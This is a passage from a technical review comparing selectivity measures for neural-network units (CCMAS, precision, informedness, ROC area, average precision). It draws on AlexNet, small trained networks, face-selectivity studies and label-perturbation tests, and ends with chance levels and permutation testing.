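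One of Martin's clothing units similarly scores 0.74 for one class and above 0.72 for two others. In the dataset's standard numbering, the three classes are ankle boots, bags and sandals. Ankle boots score highest because every image of them activates the unit above a threshold of 0.01, on a scale where the unit's maximum is 1. Sandals rank first by CCMAS, and bags rank first by precision. With scores this close, naming any one class as the unit's preference is arbitrary. Listing the scores for all the classes, rather than only the maximum, would reveal the problem.

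A search through many classes can also turn up a high score by chance, particularly if some of the classes are small.

### Comparing datasets

Advocates of informedness can reply that it is meant to be independent of the base rate. Powers argues that the base rate is a property of the population, outside the experimenter's control, and should not affect how we judge the predictor. Chicco and colleagues prefer the correlation overall but accept part of this argument. In a medical dataset, the share of participants who are ill often reflects only how many healthy people the researchers recruited for comparison. Precision and correlation in that dataset are then poor guides to how the test would perform in the wider population.

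Of the 100,000 images that Gale and colleagues used to test bus filters, 0.3% showed buses. That share depends on how the collection was put together, and there is no reason to expect it on a city street. So a bus filter's precision on those images would not carry over to the street, but its hit rate and false-alarm rate might, if the photographs resembled street scenes in other respects.

This defence holds when the number of images changes but the mix of images outside the class does not. If an investigator adds nine similar images for each image outside A, Unit 3's informedness stays at 0.90 while its precision falls from 0.53 to 0.10. Informedness is then better for comparing the two datasets, because the unit's response to each kind of image has not changed.

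For a given false-alarm rate, informedness does not depend on the base rate, but the false-alarm rate depends on which other classes are in the dataset. A unit that is active for exactly two classes scores 0.50 in a dataset of three equally sized classes, 0.89 with ten and 0.999 with a thousand. The unit behaves the same way in each dataset, but as classes are added, its second class makes up a smaller share of the images outside the first.

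Martin's averages were 0.96 for the three iris species, 0.68 for the ten handwritten digits and 0.59 for the ten types of clothing. Having more classes would favour the digits and clothing, so it cannot explain why the iris units scored highest. The comparison would be harder to trust if a dataset with more classes had scored highest.

The sizes of the other classes also affect the score, as they do for CCMAS. Martin's sigmoid unit that was inactive for one type of clothing scored 0.13 for the largest of the other nine classes. It would have scored 0.11 for each of the nine if the classes had been the same size.

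The defence fails when the question is whether an active unit means the class is present, because the answer depends on the base rate. Chicco and colleagues point out that the hit rate, the specificity and the base rate all matter here, and that no single score can preserve all three. If a paper reports them all, readers can calculate the precision for its dataset or for any other base rate.

### A perfect score with a tiny gap

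Unit 4 scores 1.0 because a threshold of 0.505 separates its two levels without error. A unit with levels of 1 and 0 gets the same score. Martin describes this as a ceiling effect, since the measure cannot distinguish between units that separate a class perfectly.

Unit 4's score is correct for these 1,000 images, but it overstates how robust the separation is. As with label correlation, a little noise would distinguish the two units. Normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 would lower Unit 4's expected informedness at the best threshold to about 0.38, but leave the other unit's at 1.0.

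Martin suggests adding the minimal gap to maximum informedness. If no threshold separates the class perfectly, the gap is 0 and the sum equals the informedness. If one does, the sum is 1 plus the gap. The sum ranges from 0 to 2, with an ideal unit scoring 2 and Unit 4 scoring 1.01. Martin's three perfectly separating units would score 1.93, 1.60 and just over 1.

The sum distinguishes between units at the top of the scale, where informedness cannot, and between units at the bottom, where the minimal gap cannot. But it also has the gap's weaknesses. Rescaling Unit 4's activations to run from 0 to 1 would raise its score from 1.01 to 2. A single stray image at 1 would lower the ideal unit's score from 2 to 0.999, which is below Unit 4's. The sum also leaves the scores of Units 3 and 5 unchanged, so it doesn't solve the problems with rare or related classes. Reporting the two numbers separately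 gives the same information and avoids a total that is hard to interpret, especially when averaged over many units.

### ROC area and average precision

Two common alternatives use every threshold instead of only the best one. The first starts from the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold falls. If a unit ranks images at random, its curve stays close to the diagonal, where the two rates are equal. Maximum informedness is the greatest height of the curve above that diagonal, as explained in *A novel nonparametric approach for estimating cut-offs in continuous risk indicators*, a paper on diabetes screening.

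The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen A image activates the unit more than a randomly chosen image from outside A does, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for random ranking and 1 for perfect separation. For a unit with only two activation levels, Powers gives the area as (hit rate − false-alarm rate + 1)/2, a rescaling of informedness.

Average precision is the precision at the threshold that just includes each A image, averaged over all A images. Random ranking gives roughly the base rate.

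| Unit | Maximum informedness | ROC area | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.505 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| 3, with 10 classes | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| 3, with 1,000 classes | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.50 |

Informedness, ROC area and average precision do not inflate the scores of the sparse units. Informedness and ROC area both overstate selectivity for rare and related classes, because both are computed from the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Average precision avoids both problems, but it depends on the base rate, so it is unsuitable for comparing datasets. All three measures give Unit 4 a perfect score.

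ROC area and maximum informedness can disagree about units with more than two activation levels. Suppose a unit's activation is 1 for half of the A images, 0 for the other half, and 0.5 for all other images. The ROC area is 0.5, the same as for random ranking, because an A image is as likely to rank below a non-A image as above it. Maximum informedness is also 0.5, but this is well above its chance level of 0, because a threshold between 0.5 and 1 picks out half of the class without a false alarm.

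Martin considered both alternatives but left them out of the main comparison. In preliminary tests, ROC area had proved "unreliable" when class sizes were unequal, while average precision had performed much like maximum informedness. The thesis gives no data for either finding. The first is surprising because, in theory, unequal class sizes should affect average precision more than ROC area. Copying every image outside A ten times would not change the hit rate or false-alarm rate at any threshold, so the ROC area would stay the same, but the average precision of any unit that did not separate the class perfectly would fall.

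Martin may have seen high ROC areas for small classes despite many false alarms. Noise is another possible explanation, because the area varies more by chance when the class is small. If a unit ranks 1,000 images at random, the standard deviation of the area is about 0.03 for a class of 100 and 0.20 for a class of two, the smallest that Martin allowed. Maximum informedness has both faults too, so neither would be a reason to prefer it. Without the data, Martin's remark is weak evidence against ROC area.

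The similarity between average precision and informedness may also be limited to datasets like Martin's, with three or ten classes. With a thousand classes, Unit 3 has an average precision of 0.01 and an informedness of 0.90.

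## What the measures say about the same units

Scores are easiest to compare when they come from the same activations. In 2020, Gale and colleagues made this comparison for AlexNet, a network from 2012. Their counts may not hold for newer image models, but the disagreements between the scores do not depend on AlexNet being current.

The researchers scored a random sample of units from AlexNet's last three hidden layers, because scoring every unit would have taken too long. The sample contained 233 of the 256 filters in the last convolutional layer (conv5), 2,738 of the 4,096 units in the first fully connected layer (fc6) and 2,239 of the 4,096 in the second (fc7). They calculated each unit's scores from the 721,536 photographs that AlexNet had classified correctly.

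### The AlexNet comparison

In fc7, 1,487 units, about two thirds of the sample, had a CCMAS above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. No unit in any of the three layers separated a class perfectly. The highest recall at perfect precision was 0.08, for fc7.255, another unit that favours Monarch butterflies. Its precision was 0.97 and its CCMAS 0.90, yet at least one image of something else activated it more strongly than 92% of the butterflies did.

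The highest-ranked units also differ between scores. For each layer, the table gives the unit with the highest CCMAS and the unit with the highest precision, calculated here over the top 100 images.

| Layer | Highest CCMAS | Precision of that unit | Highest precision | CCMAS of that unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv5 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| fc6 | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| fc7 | 0.94 | 0.11 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
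| Output | 0.99 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.99 |

In fc6, the unit with the highest CCMAS had at most one image of its highest-scoring class among the 100 images that activated it most. The units with the highest precision also had fairly high CCMAS scores, so the mismatch is smaller in that direction. The two scores agree in the output layer, where training assigns one unit to each class.

Across the sampled units, precision and CCMAS had a correlation of 0.38, so either score accounts for about 14% of the variation in the other. Precision and recall at 95% precision had a correlation of 0.30. The other four pairs among these three scores and maximum informedness had correlations of 0.15 or less. Some of these figures are low partly because recall at 95% precision was close to zero for most units, which leaves little variation to correlate with another score.

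The scores can also differ on which class a unit is most selective for. For unit fc7.0, "maypole" had the highest CCMAS (0.813), followed by "chainsaw" (0.808), but the most common class among the unit's top images was "orangutan" (14%).

Gale and colleagues contrast AlexNet, which lacks perfectly selective units, with the word-list networks, which have localist units. They suggest that AlexNet does not need such units because it identifies one image at a time, but accept that network size could also explain the difference. The number of inputs may also contribute, since any of 721,536 photographs could produce an overlap, compared with 1,000 words.

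### The Monarch butterfly unit

Unit fc6.1199 scores 0.98 on precision, 0.92 on CCMAS and 0.82 on maximum informedness. Its mean activation is 39.2 for Monarch butterflies and, calculating from the CCMAS, only about 1.6 for everything else. But its activation is zero for 72 of the 1,241 butterflies.

These scores are compatible because they describe different thresholds.

| Threshold | Butterflies above it | Other images above it | Hit rate | Precision |
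|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 60 images | 59 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| Top 100 images | 95 | 5 | 0.08 | 0.95 |
| Highest informedness | about 1,060 to 1,169 | about 25,000 to 88,000 | 0.86 to 0.94 | 0.01 to 0.04 |

The last row gives ranges because Gale and colleagues do not report the counts at that threshold. The ranges follow from the unit's informedness, the 72 butterflies at zero, and a statement that, for every unit, at least 96% of the images above this threshold were false alarms.

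The paper puts the false discovery proportion, which one of the figures labels "false alarm proportion", at over 99% for both fc6.1199 and unit 3290. Unit 3290 also responds to Monarch butterflies and had the highest informedness of any unit, at 0.91. The false discovery proportion cannot be as high as 99% for either unit.

For unit 3290, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate is 0.91. The hit rate cannot exceed 1, so the false-alarm rate is at most 0.09. With 720,295 images of other classes, that allows about 64,800 false alarms. If all 1,241 butterflies are also above the threshold, the false discovery proportion is

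64,800 / (64,800 + 1,241) = 0.98.

A lower hit rate would reduce the false discovery proportion, because the false-alarm rate would have to fall by the same amount to keep the difference between the two rates at 0.91. For fc6.1199, at most 1,169 butterflies can be above a positive threshold, so the hit rate is at most 0.94, the false-alarm rate at most 0.12, and the false discovery proportion at most 98.7%.

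The preprint and the accepted manuscript of the journal article both give the figure as "over 99%", so the correction applies to both. Even with the correction, neither unit is a good indicator of butterflies, because each has at least 24 false alarms for every hit at the threshold with the highest informedness.

### Pictures made to excite a unit

Gale and colleagues also tested activation maximization, which creates an image to excite a unit instead of searching for one in a dataset. A program starts with an image from a generator network and adjusts it in small steps to raise the unit's activation while keeping the image realistic. The researchers made 100 images for each unit and arranged them in a single panel.

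They prepared 3,299 panels, covering all 256 conv5 filters, 2,048 fc6 units and 995 output units. Five or six paid volunteers looked at each panel, said whether its images had an object, animal or place in common, and named it if they said yes. If at least 80% of a panel's volunteers said yes, the researchers compared the names with the class of the photograph that activated the unit most and with the class that had the highest CCMAS.

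| | conv5 | fc6 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" answers | 21.7% | 21.0% | 71.2% |
| Units with at least 80% "yes" answers | 4.3% | 3.1% | 59.3% |
| Of these, name matched the most active image | 34.1% | 23.3% | 95.4% |
| Of these, name matched the highest CCMAS class | 0% | 18.9% | 94.6% |

For one conv5 filter, all the volunteers saw dogs. The photograph that activated the filter most showed a flat-coated retriever, but the filter's highest CCMAS was for "monitor". For one fc6 unit, volunteers saw green peppers or apples. The photograph that activated this unit most showed Granny Smith apples, and its highest CCMAS was for the same class.

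The conv5 matches are weak evidence because they rest on only about 11 filters. Volunteers were also told to answer "no" if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture, so a low share of "yes" answers does not mean the other units were uninterpretable. The fc6 result is firmer because it rests on about 60 units. Most people recognised the pictures these units produced as some object, yet no unit in that layer was highly selective for a class by the stricter scores, so a recognisable picture is not enough to show class selectivity.

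### The word "detector"

A defender of the earlier work could reply that this is a dispute about the word "detector". Unit fc6.1199 easily passes the 0.75 criterion that later papers credit to Zhou and colleagues. Martin grants that Zhou and colleagues did not define the word in any other way or claim that detectors differ in kind from less selective units. Gale and colleagues partly agree, but they think the word implies more than 8% recall at perfect precision.

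The reply is fair about the label. But "detector" has an established meaning in neuroscience, which Martin explains as a cell that represents a significant event and triggers a response. Readers may therefore expect a bus detector to be active for most buses and inactive for most other things. Researchers can avoid this misunderstanding, whatever they call the unit, by stating its hit rate and precision.

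The AlexNet results also do not settle whether units meet the milder definition of a detector, in which hits must outnumber both misses and false alarms. For fc6.1199, this requires a threshold that at least 621 butterfly images exceed, with fewer images of other classes above it than butterflies. The unit fails at all three reported thresholds, but these are either much stricter or much looser than the definition requires, and the unit could pass at a threshold between them.

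### Small networks

Martin made a similar comparison on networks small enough to train many times. The comparison covered three designs, four sizes from 20 to 400 hidden units and three datasets, with three runs of each combination, which made 108 networks. Thirty failed to learn their task, either doing no better than chance or getting fewer than two answers right for some class. The other 78 had 9,547 units in total that were active for at least one input.

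| Networks | Number | Minimal gap | CCMAS | Precision | Maximum informedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 36 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Handwritten digits | 28 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Clothing | 14 | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Sigmoid, one layer | 32 | 0.11 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| ReLU, one layer | 19 | 0.21 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| ReLU, four layers | 27 | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
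| 20 hidden units | 14 | 0.15 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 40 hidden units | 17 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 200 hidden units | 24 | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| 400 hidden units | 23 | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.72 |

The thesis describes these figures as averages across units, but they seem to give each network equal weight. This matters because large networks contain most of the units. Weighting the four network sizes by their number of units would lower the overall average informedness from 0.79 to about 0.74. For clothing, average informedness is 0.59 but the median is only 0.001, so a typical clothing unit was hardly selective.

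The measures disagree even more when cut-offs are applied. Of the 4,194 units trained on iris flowers, 97% had a precision above 0.75, the criterion for a "detector". Two thirds separated one species perfectly, but only 2% had a minimal gap above 0.5, the original criterion for a localist unit.

### Four sample units

Martin picked nine units, labelled a to i, to show where the scores diverge. Four of them cover the main cases.

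| Unit | Trained on | Minimal gap | CCMAS | Precision | Maximum informedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | digits | below 0.01 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| d | clothing | 0 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| g | digits | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | below 0.01 |
| i | clothing | 0 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

Unit c is more active for every picture of the digit 1 than for any other picture. Unit g is active for only one picture of a 1. Both units have perfect CCMAS and precision scores and almost the same minimal gap. Their scores differ widely only on informedness.

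Unit d is the clothing unit for which CCMAS, precision and informedness are each highest for a different class. All three scores are in the middle of the range, so a reader who saw only one could not tell that the measures disagree. The measures can also be highest for the same class but differ on how selective the unit is. For unit e, all three are highest for the same type of clothing, but CCMAS is 0.43, precision is 0.38 and informedness is 0.75.

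Unit i is the sigmoid unit that is inactive for exactly one type of clothing. Its low scores are correct for ON selectivity, but it scores 1.0 on all four measures when the analyst also allows OFF selectivity. The scores of unit h, which was trained on digits, also rise, with informedness going from 0.26 to 0.76 and CCMAS from 0.15 to 0.84. For these two units, whether the analyst looks for low activity matters more than which measure they use.

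### Findings that depend on the measure

Units in larger networks are less selective by some measures but not by others. Informedness falls from 0.90 in the smallest networks to 0.72 in the largest, and the minimal gap also tends to be smaller in larger networks. Martin found both effects statistically significant. CCMAS rises from 0.72 to 0.80 and precision hardly changes, and neither change was significant.

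The effect of network size on informedness is also less certain than it looks, because many of the small networks failed to learn. All 36 iris networks succeeded, compared with 42 of the other 72. Iris networks therefore make up 9 of the 14 smallest networks that learned, but only 9 of the 23 largest. Iris units score highest on informedness, so the change in the mix of datasets alone would lower the average from about 0.85 in the smallest networks to about 0.77 in the largest. That could account for almost half of the drop.

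The same problem affects the comparison of activation functions. All four scores are higher for single-layer ReLU networks than for single-layer sigmoid networks, which Martin takes as a sign that ReLU units are more selective. But 12 of the 19 ReLU networks had learned the iris task, and only 12 of the 32 sigmoid networks had. The mix of datasets alone would give an average informedness of about 0.85 for the ReLU networks and 0.77 for the sigmoid networks. The actual averages are 0.82 and 0.77, so informedness provides no evidence that the activation function matters.

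The mix cannot explain the much larger differences in CCMAS and precision. On its own, it would give both designs a CCMAS of about 0.77, and precisions of 0.90 and 0.84. It is still more likely that much of the difference arises because these measures are inflated for sparse units.

The evidence that later layers are more selective is stronger. From the first to the last layer of the four-layer networks, the average minimal gap rose from 0.03 to 0.10, CCMAS from 0.76 to 0.89, precision from 0.81 to 0.95 and informedness from 0.64 to 0.74. These comparisons are within the same networks, so a different mix of datasets cannot explain the increases. However, most of the increase in CCMAS comes between the first two layers, while informedness increases most between the last two.

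Even in the last layer, 17% of units had an informedness below 0.1, whereas very few had a low CCMAS or precision. Selectivity rises with depth on all these measures, but the number of unselective units that remain depends on which measure is used.

### Face selectivity

Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, compared four scores that neuroscientists use to find brain regions selective for faces. They applied them to a version of VGG-16 trained to recognise both faces and objects, using a set of pictures designed for locating such regions in the brain. The four criteria for a face-selective response were:

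- a face selectivity index above 0.3, which they describe as a response at least twice as strong to faces as to other pictures
- a d′ above 0.65, where d′ is a difference of means relative to the spread of the activations
- a significant preference for faces over all other classes in a Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which compares ranks
- a significant preference for faces over each other category in a series of t-tests

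The index appears to have the same form as CCMAS, in which a ratio of 2 to 1 gives a score of 0.33.

They ran the comparison at two levels in each of five layers, once treating every position in a filter's map as a separate element and once reducing each map to a single number. For separate positions, the index classed up to 20% as face-selective, while each of the other criteria classed at most 3%. For whole filters, d′ gave the highest proportion of selective filters, up to 35%. Reducing the maps to their mean consistently gave fewer selective filters than using the maximum or the square root of the summed squares.

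These percentages depend on the cut-offs as well as the scores. A d′ of 0.65 is not inherently equivalent to an index of 0.3, and a significance test is easier to pass with more pictures. Rankings do not depend on cut-offs. In the last convolutional layer, d′ and the two tests ranked filters similarly, but the index ranked them differently. One likely reason is that the index, like CCMAS, ignores how much activations vary within a category.

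Lado and Dobs also ranked filters by how much switching them off damaged face recognition. The index came closest to that ranking, but the absolute correlation was only 0.29. For each score, they then trained a simple classifier to distinguish 100 people using the activations of 96 filters chosen by that score. Accuracy was very similar for all four scores, which suggests that the choice of score matters little for finding a group of filters that together carry information about faces. However, 96 randomly chosen filters might do nearly as well in a network trained on faces, so the result does not show that all four scores pick out unusually informative filters.

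Agreement between the scores increased with depth in a trained network but not in an untrained one. From the seventh convolutional layer onwards, the scores agreed more in the trained network. Conclusions about early layers may therefore depend more on the choice of score. Only the index showed a clear rise in face selectivity with depth, so the pattern in Martin's networks does not hold for every category and every score.

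### Measures in recent studies

Studies from 2025 and 2026 apply related scores to much newer networks, and no single score has become standard.

Some measures use the full ranking of inputs. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) scores units in language models by average precision, ranking sentences by each unit's value at the final word or word fragment. It uses the value before the activation function, which avoids large groups of ties at zero. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) uses ROC area to study a vision transformer, a type of image model, with some of its weights removed. It scores the 50 units with the largest estimated effect on each class, including units that suppress the class. A second measure, based on how a unit's peak activation is shared among classes, indicates how many classes the unit responds to.

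*Sparse but Not Simpler* applies the same two measures to the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. ROC area is useful here because it does not inflate the scores of sparse units. A feature active for half of a class and for nothing else would score 0.75, because the inactive half would tie with the other images.

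Other studies still rely on the strongest activations. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) examines 24,576 neurons in the image half of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. It counts how often each feature occurs among a neuron's top images and calculates the entropy of those counts, which is low when a few features dominate. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* takes each neuron's top 20 images from a set of 50,000 generated ones, then uses a model that handles images and text to judge whether they show one visual feature or several unrelated ones. Zhou and colleagues used paid workers for this task.

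A third group compares class averages or how often a neuron is active. *Olfactory-Inspired Sparse Combinatorial Coding for Low-Resource Named Entity Recognition* (2026) trains a network to find names of people, places and organisations in text. It subtracts a unit's lowest class mean from its highest and divides the difference by the highest. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) records the share of sounds in each class that give a neuron a positive activation, and uses the entropy of those shares to find neurons that favour a few classes. *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (2026) studies models that process speech and text, and selects neurons by how much more often they are active for one of two classes than for the other. This difference is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold of zero, calculated over positions within the recordings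 instead of whole recordings.

These three scores give different results for the five example units. A lower entropy score means greater selectivity, and the maximum with ten classes is 2.30.

| Unit | Range of class means | Entropy of activation rates | Difference in activation rates, A and the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 2.30 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 1.73 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 2.30 | 0 |
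| 5 | 1.0 | 0.69 | 0.89 |

The first two scores rate Unit 1 as perfectly selective, although it is active for only one image. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* guards against this by discarding the 5% of neurons with the least activity and then keeping those with the highest activation rate for a class. A neuron that responded to 1% of a class would be unlikely to pass both steps. The range of class means has only a cut-off of one millionth as a safeguard, and this excludes only units that are almost completely inactive. It also gives a perfect score to any unit that is inactive for just one class, such as Martin's unit i.

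The difference in activation rates is correctly low for Unit 1, but it is 0 for Unit 4, even though that unit separates the class perfectly. All of Unit 4's activations are positive, so a threshold of zero does not divide them.

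## Checking a measure against known answers and against chance

If a score is wrong for a unit whose behaviour is fully known, nobody should rely on it for other units. Oikarinen and colleagues devised checks of this kind for scoring text explanations of units, such as "responds to dogs". To score an explanation, a person or a model marks the inputs that fit it, and a formula compares those marks with the unit's activations. Scores for a class use the same formulas with class labels in place of the marks, so the checks apply to them too.

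### A unit that responds to pets

The simplest check uses six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit is active for the dogs and the cat, so the correct label is "pet".

| Label | Precision | Hit rate | IoU | Informedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | undefined |

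For a unit that is active for all pets and nothing else, precision is 1 for both "pet" and "animal", so it can't be used to rule out a label that is too broad. The hit rate is 1 for "dog", "cat" and "pet", so it can't be used to rule out a label that is too narrow. The intersection over union (IoU) is 1 only for "pet". Oikarinen and colleagues call precision "recall" and the hit rate "precision" because they treat the unit's activity as the truth and the label as a prediction of it.

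Informedness, which is not part of their example, is also higher for "pet" than for "dog", but the margin depends on how common dogs are. With 1,000 more pictures of other things, none of which activated the unit, informedness for "dog" would rise from 0.75 to 0.999, while the IoU would stay at 0.67.

### Removing and adding labels

Two tests generalise this example. The Missing Labels test removes half of the positive labels at random, which makes the label too narrow. The Extra Labels test doubles the number of positive labels by adding new ones at random, which makes it too broad. If the original label was right, a sound measure should give a lower score in both tests.

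Oikarinen and colleagues tried 18 measures on simulated ideal units, which are active for exactly the labelled inputs, and on real units in eight settings. Four settings used output or late hidden units from image classifiers for ImageNet or photographs of places. Two used units that detect features of birds, such as wing colour. The other two used output units from two sizes of the language model GPT-2, one unit for each of the 500 most common words or word fragments. A measure passed if its score fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of units in every test.

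In the table, the ideal unit starts with a score of 1 for a class that makes up one input in a thousand. The last two columns give the average share of real units whose score dropped.

| Measure | Ideal unit, labels missing | Ideal unit, labels added | Real units, labels missing | Real units, labels added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.50 | 1.0 | 98.7% | 0% |
| Hit rate | 1.0 | 0.50 | 45.7% | 99.8% |
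| IoU | 0.50 | 0.50 | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Label correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Informedness at a fixed threshold | 0.9995 | 0.50 | 64.2% | 99.5% |
| ROC area | 0.9997 | 0.75 | 52.8% | 100% |
| Average precision | 0.50 | 0.50 | 99.2% | 95.6% |
| Difference of class means | 0.9995 | 0.50 | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| CCMAS | 0.999 | 1.0 | not tested | not tested |

Label correlation and IoU passed, as did cosine similarity, the F1 score (which always ranks units in the same order as IoU) and a version of average precision that treats the unit's activity as the ground truth. Ordinary average precision was borderline, failing only for a simulated concept present in half of all inputs. Few classes are that common.

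The hit rate fails the Missing Labels test because a random half of a class has, on average, the same hit rate as the whole class, so the score drops only about half the time. Informedness fails because, when a class is rare, the false alarms created by removing half its labels are a tiny share of all the inputs outside it. Informedness dropped for 98% to 100% of units on the bird features, which each appear in at least 5% of the pictures, but for only 45% to 49% of units in the other six settings.

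CCMAS would fail both tests on this ideal unit. Adding labels halves the class mean but leaves the mean for the rest at 0. CCMAS divides the difference between these means by their sum, and both halve, so the score stays at 1.

The result for top-k precision depends on k. If k equals the class size, the score falls to about 0.5 in both tests. If k is capped at the number of active images, as in Martin's version, adding labels leaves the score at 1. The minimal gap falls to 0 in both tests for an ideal unit, but most real units already score 0 and cannot fall further.

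The results for IoU are weaker than its average suggests. For output units of the places classifier, IoU dropped for only 57% of units in the Missing Labels test, possibly because the threshold was very strict. If few images exceed the threshold, IoU nearly equals the hit rate, and removing half the labels barely changes the hit rate. IoU also had an advantage in the two hidden-layer settings, because Oikarinen and colleagues defined the correct label there as the one with the highest IoU.

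Real labels are rarely too broad or too narrow at random. The researchers therefore repeated the tests on ImageNet using related classes from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning. They replaced each class with the smallest broader category that contained it, or each broad category with its largest subclass. Scores on the measures that had passed the earlier tests on this network still dropped for over 90% of units.

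Oikarinen and colleagues stress that passing both tests is necessary but not sufficient. Cosine similarity passes both, but adding a constant to every activation changes its value. In a further test on the bird units, adding 1 to every activation cut the measure's success at identifying the correct labels from 0.90 to 0.04.

### What the failures mean for a class score

A measure that fails the Extra Labels test does not distinguish a unit that responds to a whole class from one that responds to half of it, so it can overstate the selectivity of sparse units. A measure that fails the Missing Labels test does not distinguish a unit that responds to one class from one that responds to two.

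Informedness's second failure also comes from ignoring the base rate. Oikarinen and colleagues advise against relying on any failing measure alone, and reporting precision alongside informedness would address that concern.

Unlike an explanation, which can be any phrase, a class must come from a fixed list. If the list includes "dog" and "cat" but not "pet", even a measure that passes both tests can only match a unit to the closest class available.

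### Units with a known class

Oikarinen and colleagues also tested measures on units with a known correct label, mostly output units. In ten settings, they used each measure to score every pairing of a unit with a label, then checked whether the correct pairings ranked above the incorrect ones. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores close to 0. Label correlation scored highest, at 0.88. IoU and informedness both scored 0.81, ROC area 0.76, average precision 0.69 and precision 0.67.

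With only the 1,000 ImageNet classes, label correlation and average precision both ranked the pairings almost perfectly. After the researchers added 400 broader categories and a unit for each, label correlation's score fell to 0.94 and average precision's fell to 0.11. This is probably because an output unit for one breed of dog is also more active for other dogs than for anything else, so its average precision for "dog" is almost as high as for its own breed.

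These results may not apply to hidden units, which training does not assign to a label. But they show that a measure can look excellent until the candidates include related ones.

### The best of many classes

Testing a unit against more classes can only raise its highest score, so even a unit whose activations are unrelated to the classes will seem to prefer one of them.

For maximum informedness, the size of this effect follows from a standard formula for the one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which equals a unit's score for one class. If the activations are unrelated to the class, the chance that this score exceeds t is about

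exp(−2mt²), where m = n(N − n)/N,

n is the class size and N is the number of images. When the class is rare, m is close to n. With K classes of equal size, the expected number of classes that score above t is therefore K × exp(−2nt²). The best score typically lies near the point where this number is 1, which gives

t = √(ln K / (2n)).

With 1,000 classes of 50 images, t is √(6.91/100), or about 0.26. With 1,000 images per class, it is about 0.06.

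| Images per class | Average for a single class | Typical best of 1,000 classes | Exceeded by 5% of units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

Searching through many units further raises the score expected by chance. The AlexNet comparison covered 5,210 hidden units and about 720 images per class. By the same calculation, the best of those units would reach only about 0.10 by chance, so the search does not explain unit fc6.1199's score of 0.82.

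The formula assumes that every ordering of the images is equally likely, that no activations are tied, and that the classes are rare, equal in size and not too small. Near-duplicate photographs break the first assumption. If a class of 50 consists of ten scenes photographed five times each, it behaves more like a class of ten, which raises the chance level. The classes do not have to be independent, because the calculation uses only the expected number of high scores.

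Tied activations lower the chance level for informedness. Suppose a unit is active for a random 1% of images, always at the same level, in a dataset with 50 images in each of 1,000 classes. The class with the most active images will typically have four, which gives an informedness of 0.08 − 0.01, or 0.07. The same class has a CCMAS of 0.78, so a fairly high CCMAS can arise by chance even in a dataset of 50,000 images.

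Label correlation is much less prone to this problem when a unit has no extreme activations. In the same dataset, a unit with no class information would typically have a correlation of only about 0.015 with its best class. Each measure needs its own chance level, because a score of 0.2 that could be luck on one measure could be strong evidence on another.

### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test estimates the chance level without a formula. It works for any measure and automatically allows for ties and unequal classes.

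1. Compute the unit's score in the usual way, searching through all classes and thresholds.
2. Shuffle the class labels among the images, leaving the activations and the class sizes unchanged.
3. Repeat the whole search with the shuffled labels and record the best score.
4. Do this 999 times.
5. Count the shuffled scores that are at least as high as the real one, add 1 and divide by 1,000. The result is the p-value.

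The search in step 3 must cover every class. If the analyst fixes the class that won in step 1 and shuffles only its labels, the test compares the best of 1,000 real scores with a single random score from each shuffle. With 50 images per class, those random scores would average 0.09, but the correct baseline is about 0.26.

With 999 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 0.001. In a layer of 4,096 units with no class information, about four would reach it by chance. To allow for this, the analyst can apply the same shuffled labels to every unit, record the highest score in the layer each time, and compare the real scores with those maxima. If the images come in groups, such as frames from the same video, the analyst should keep each group together when shuffling.

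A unit with a low p-value can still have low selectivity. With 1,000 images per class, an informedness of 0.10 is well above the chance level, but the unit barely separates the class from the others. Papers should therefore report the score along with the p-value.

### Choosing on one half and scoring on the other

Another check removes the advantage gained by searching over classes and thresholds. The analyst randomly splits each class's examples into two halves, finds the best class and threshold on the first half, and computes informedness for that pair on the second. Oikarinen and colleagues similarly recommend using different data to write an explanation and to score it.

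With 50 images per class, 25 in each half, a unit with no class information would typically get a first score of about 0.37 by chance. Its second score averages 0 and would usually fall between −0.2 and 0.2. If a unit truly separates a class, its second score would be only somewhat lower than its first.

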